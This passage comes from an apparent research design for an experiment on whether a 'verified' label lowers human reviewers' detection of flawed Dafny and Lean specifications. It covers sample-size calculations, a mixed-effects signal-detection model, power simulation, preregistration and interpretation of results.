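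Researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ when each person makes m judgements and the intraclass correlation is ρ. Here m is 5 and ρ is 0.2, so the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. This raises the sample at each level from 167 judgements to about 300, or 60 people. The experiment can use the same 120 people for both questions, because 60 see the label and 60 don't, while 60 have the short limit and 60 have the long one.

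The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. If it is 0.1, 94 people are enough, and if it is 0.4, the experiment needs 174. Longer sessions would tire the reviewers and reduce the number needed only a little. With ten flawed items each instead of five, the experiment would still need 94 people at a correlation of 0.2.

An *interaction* would mean that the label does more harm under one time limit than under the other. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the label's effect under the long limit from its effect under the short one. Each of those effects comes from half the participants, so it has twice the variance of the overall effect, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. An interaction of 15 points therefore needs about 480 people, four times as many as an overall effect of the same size.

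The next table shows how large a fall from 50% this design could detect with the sample sizes of earlier experiments.

| People | Experiment with that sample | Smallest fall detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Collins and colleagues; Faria and colleagues | 47 points |
| 14 | Carreira and colleagues | 38 points |
| 29 | Tufano and colleagues | 29 points |
| 62 | Siu and colleagues | 20 points |
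| 86 | Kaufman and Murali | 18 points |
| 120 | The proposed design | 15 points |
| 385 | Singh and colleagues | 9 points |

The figures for the smallest samples are very rough because the formula is inaccurate with so few people. Those experiments had other designs and often looked for larger effects, so the figures are not a criticism of them. But a sample of seven or 14 would be useless for this question unless the label made people miss nearly every flaw. Even Singh and colleagues had too few people to detect a 15-point interaction with this design.

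### The statistical model

Researchers could compare detection rates by counting the verdicts in each group. To find out whether sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c) has changed, and to allow for differences between people and items, they need multilevel regression. This design uses a *mixed-effects logistic model*, which combines average effects, such as the label's, with *random effects* for individual people and items.

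If p is the probability that a participant rejects an item, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + L(a₁ + b₁x) + D(a₂ + b₂x) + LD(a₃ + b₃x) + (u + vx) + (w + qx)

The left side is the *log-odds* of a rejection, which is 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The researchers know three of the quantities on the right:

- x is ½ for a flawed item and −½ for a sound one
- L is ½ if the participant sees the label and −½ if not
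- D is ½ for the short time limit and −½ for the long one

Software estimates the rest from the verdicts. For an average participant and pair, the log-odds of a rejection are a + b/2 for flawed items and a − b/2 for sound ones, so b measures how well people tell the two apart and a measures how readily they reject in general. Dividing by about 1.8 converts them to the usual scale, so d′ ≈ b/1.8 and c ≈ −a/1.8. For someone who rejects 50% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones, this gives d′ = 0.91 and c = 0.46, while the exact formulas give 0.99 and 0.50.

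*Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026), a tutorial about people guessing whether a speed-dating partner is interested in them, uses a *probit* model instead. This model replaces the log-odds with z(p), so b is exactly d′ and a is exactly −c. Either model will do, as long as the researchers choose one in advance.

The coefficients a₁ and b₁ describe the effect of the label. A negative b₁ means the label makes people worse at telling flawed items from sound ones, and a negative a₁ means it makes them more inclined to approve. The change in detection is a₁ + b₁/2, which is about −0.62 for a fall from 50% to 35%. Similarly, a₂ and b₂ describe the effect of the deadline, and a₃ and b₃ describe the interaction between the label and the deadline.

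Coding x as ½ and −½ helps prevent a misreading of a₁. Many researchers would code flawed items as 1 and sound ones as 0, but then a₁ describes the label's effect on sound items only, and the change in bias becomes −(a₁ + b₁/2), as Samara shows for the probit version. Anyone who treated a₁ alone as the change in bias could report a shift that hadn't happened.

The letters u and v stand for one participant's general readiness to reject and their skill, compared with the average participant. The letters w and q stand for how readily people reject the members of a pair of twins and how easily they tell them apart, compared with the average pair. Most people rejected both assertions for Kaufman and Murali's function `match_parens` and accepted both for `common`, so w would be high for the first and low for the second. Hardly anyone could tell the right assertion from the wrong one for either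 function, so q would be negative for both.

Including terms for differences between items can make an estimate's interval much wider. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, fit such models to data modelled on a real experiment in which 106 people judged 40 stimuli as lies or truths. The 95% interval for average d′ ran from −0.09 to 0.10 without random effects for the stimuli and from −0.37 to 0.36 with them, about four times as wide.

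Differences in difficulty between pairs affect the comparison between groups less, because every group sees the same pairs. But the label may do more harm on some pairs than on others, so researchers should also add random effects that let the influence of the label and the deadline vary from pair to pair.

### Simulating the experiment first

The sample-size formula doesn't include this variation between pairs. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and items. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people with 40 items each. Experiments on verdicts about specifications have the same problem, but the 1,600 figure can't be applied to them.

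Suppose the label lowers detection by 15 percentage points on average, but the size of the drop varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then 120 people and 30 pairs give about 70% power instead of 80%. With 15 pairs, power falls to about 62%. Recruiting more people would help, but with very few pairs, no number of people would raise power to 80%.

Researchers can get a better estimate by simulation. They choose plausible values for every parameter in the model, simulate the verdicts of 120 participants, and analyse these as they would real ones. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the share of runs with a significant effect is the estimated power. If it is too low, they add people or pairs and try again. The simulation should track the main quantity of interest, here the change in the detection rate. Samara's example tracks only how precisely the model estimates one coefficient,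 and she warns against treating its sample of 40 people with ten judgements each as a general rule.

### Preregistration

Before the first session, the researchers post a dated plan that they can't change afterwards. It contains the items and the answer key, the rules for excluding people, the analysis code and the two main hypotheses, which are that the label and the deadline each lower the detection rate. All other analyses are exploratory, including the test for an interaction between the label and the deadline, for which the sample is too small.

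Testing two hypotheses at the 5% level gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm if neither effect exists. To keep the overall chance at 5%, researchers can test each at 2.5%, which raises the required sample size from 120 to about 145.

The plan should also specify what counts as catching a flaw. The main analysis uses verdicts, because the model requires them for both sound and flawed items. Counting only rejections with a valid justification is a better measure of catching flaws, but it gives a lower baseline rate. If reviewers catch only 31% of flaws by this stricter count without the label, a fall by the same proportion, to about 22%, takes roughly twice as many people to detect. The researchers should report both measures.

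Finally, they should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. Vuorre and Zloteanu treat differences in d′ of less than 0.1 as practically zero, a limit they call arbitrary. This experiment can't measure d′ nearly that precisely. A more realistic rule is to conclude that the label does no serious harm only if the 95% interval excludes a fall in detection of ten points or more. Even if the label is harmless, the results from 120 people would meet this rule less than half the time.

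### Reading the possible results

Suppose participants who don't see the label reject 50% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones, while participants who see it reject 35% of flawed items. The interpretation of that drop depends on the second group's false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items they reject.

| Sound items rejected with the label | d′ (1.0 without the label) | c (0.5 without the label) | Interpretation |
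| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 1.0 | 0.9 | Readier to approve, equally able to spot flaws |
| 16% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Some of each |
| 27% | 0.2 | 0.5 | Less able to spot flaws |

If the label only makes reviewers more willing to approve, a team might counter it by telling them how serious a missed flaw would be. If it makes them worse at spotting flaws, they are probably reading less carefully, and the warning would mostly produce more false alarms. The middle row would be hard to establish, because with 120 people the interval for the change in d′ is about ±0.4, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.6 might be due to chance.

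If reviewers who see the label reject fewer flawed items but give just as many valid justifications, the label has mainly removed rejections made for the wrong reasons. That would be much less worrying than a fall in both rejections and valid justifications.

The label may also help reviewers by freeing them to concentrate on the specification. A rise in d′ wouldn't prove this explanation, because the software doesn't record where people look.

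If the label makes no significant difference, the researchers should first look at the manipulation checks. If few people remember the line above the items, the researchers can conclude little about a more prominent notice. If most people remember it, the researchers can use the interval, which would extend about ten points on either side of the estimate, to see which effects remain possible. If d′ is close to 0 in all four groups, the items were too hard and the researchers can't tell whether the label matters.

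Reviewers will presumably catch fewer flaws under the short limit, and the size of the drop would help a team decide how long to allow for reviews. Here too, d′ and c distinguish reviewers who ran out of time to find the flaw from those who approved whatever they hadn't finished.

If the label lowers the detection rate by 15 points for reviewers with a deadline and has no effect on the others, the average fall is 7.5 points, which this experiment would detect only about 29% of the time. The interval for the interaction between label and deadline would extend about 21 points in each direction, so a non-significant interaction would be no evidence that the label has the same effect with and without a deadline.

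The experiment would not measure a real team's detection rates, and specialists may respond to the label differently from people who learned to read Dafny that day.

### Adapting it to Lean theorem statements

The same design can test whether people notice when a formal theorem differs from the one its author meant. Participants see a theorem in ordinary language, its Lean statement and every definition the statement depends on. They don't see the proof or Lean's blue ticks. The label becomes "Lean has accepted a proof of this statement."

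Both twins again need accepted proofs, which rules out false statements. The simplest solution is to use flawed statements that follow from the sound ones. One example is the half-theorem from the experiment by Collins and colleagues, that every solution of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) has the form 5n + 2. The full theorem also includes the converse and so implies this half, which means Lean can accept proofs of both.

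Another suitable flaw is an assumption that nothing satisfies. If the misgrouped clause "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B" from the LeetCode problems were one of a theorem's assumptions, the theorem would be true but empty. The twins would differ by one pair of brackets. Sosso and colleagues found 12 specifications in CLEVER with grouping errors like this, and 15 that had "and" where they needed "if … then". People made these errors, so researchers should analyse them separately from flaws that current models produce.

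Marking takes more work in Lean than in Dafny, because many theorems have no input and output to test. Participants can instead name something that the intended theorem implies and the Lean statement doesn't. For the example above, a good answer is that 7 is a solution. A marker who doesn't know the participant's group can compare each answer with both twins.

The hardest part is finding 120 people who can read Lean. Because so few are available, researchers should drop the deadline and use a crossover design, in which each person does one session with the label and one without it, a week apart. Each session has five flawed and five sound statements, all from different pairs. Differences in skill largely cancel out, so the multiplier falls from 1.8 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each condition then needs 134 judgements instead of 167, which 27 people can provide.

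This saving assumes that the label affects everyone about equally and that the first session doesn't influence the second. With 27 people, researchers could hardly check either assumption. But recruiting 27 Lean users is realistic, and if the effect appears in both halves of the group, a larger experiment would be worth running.
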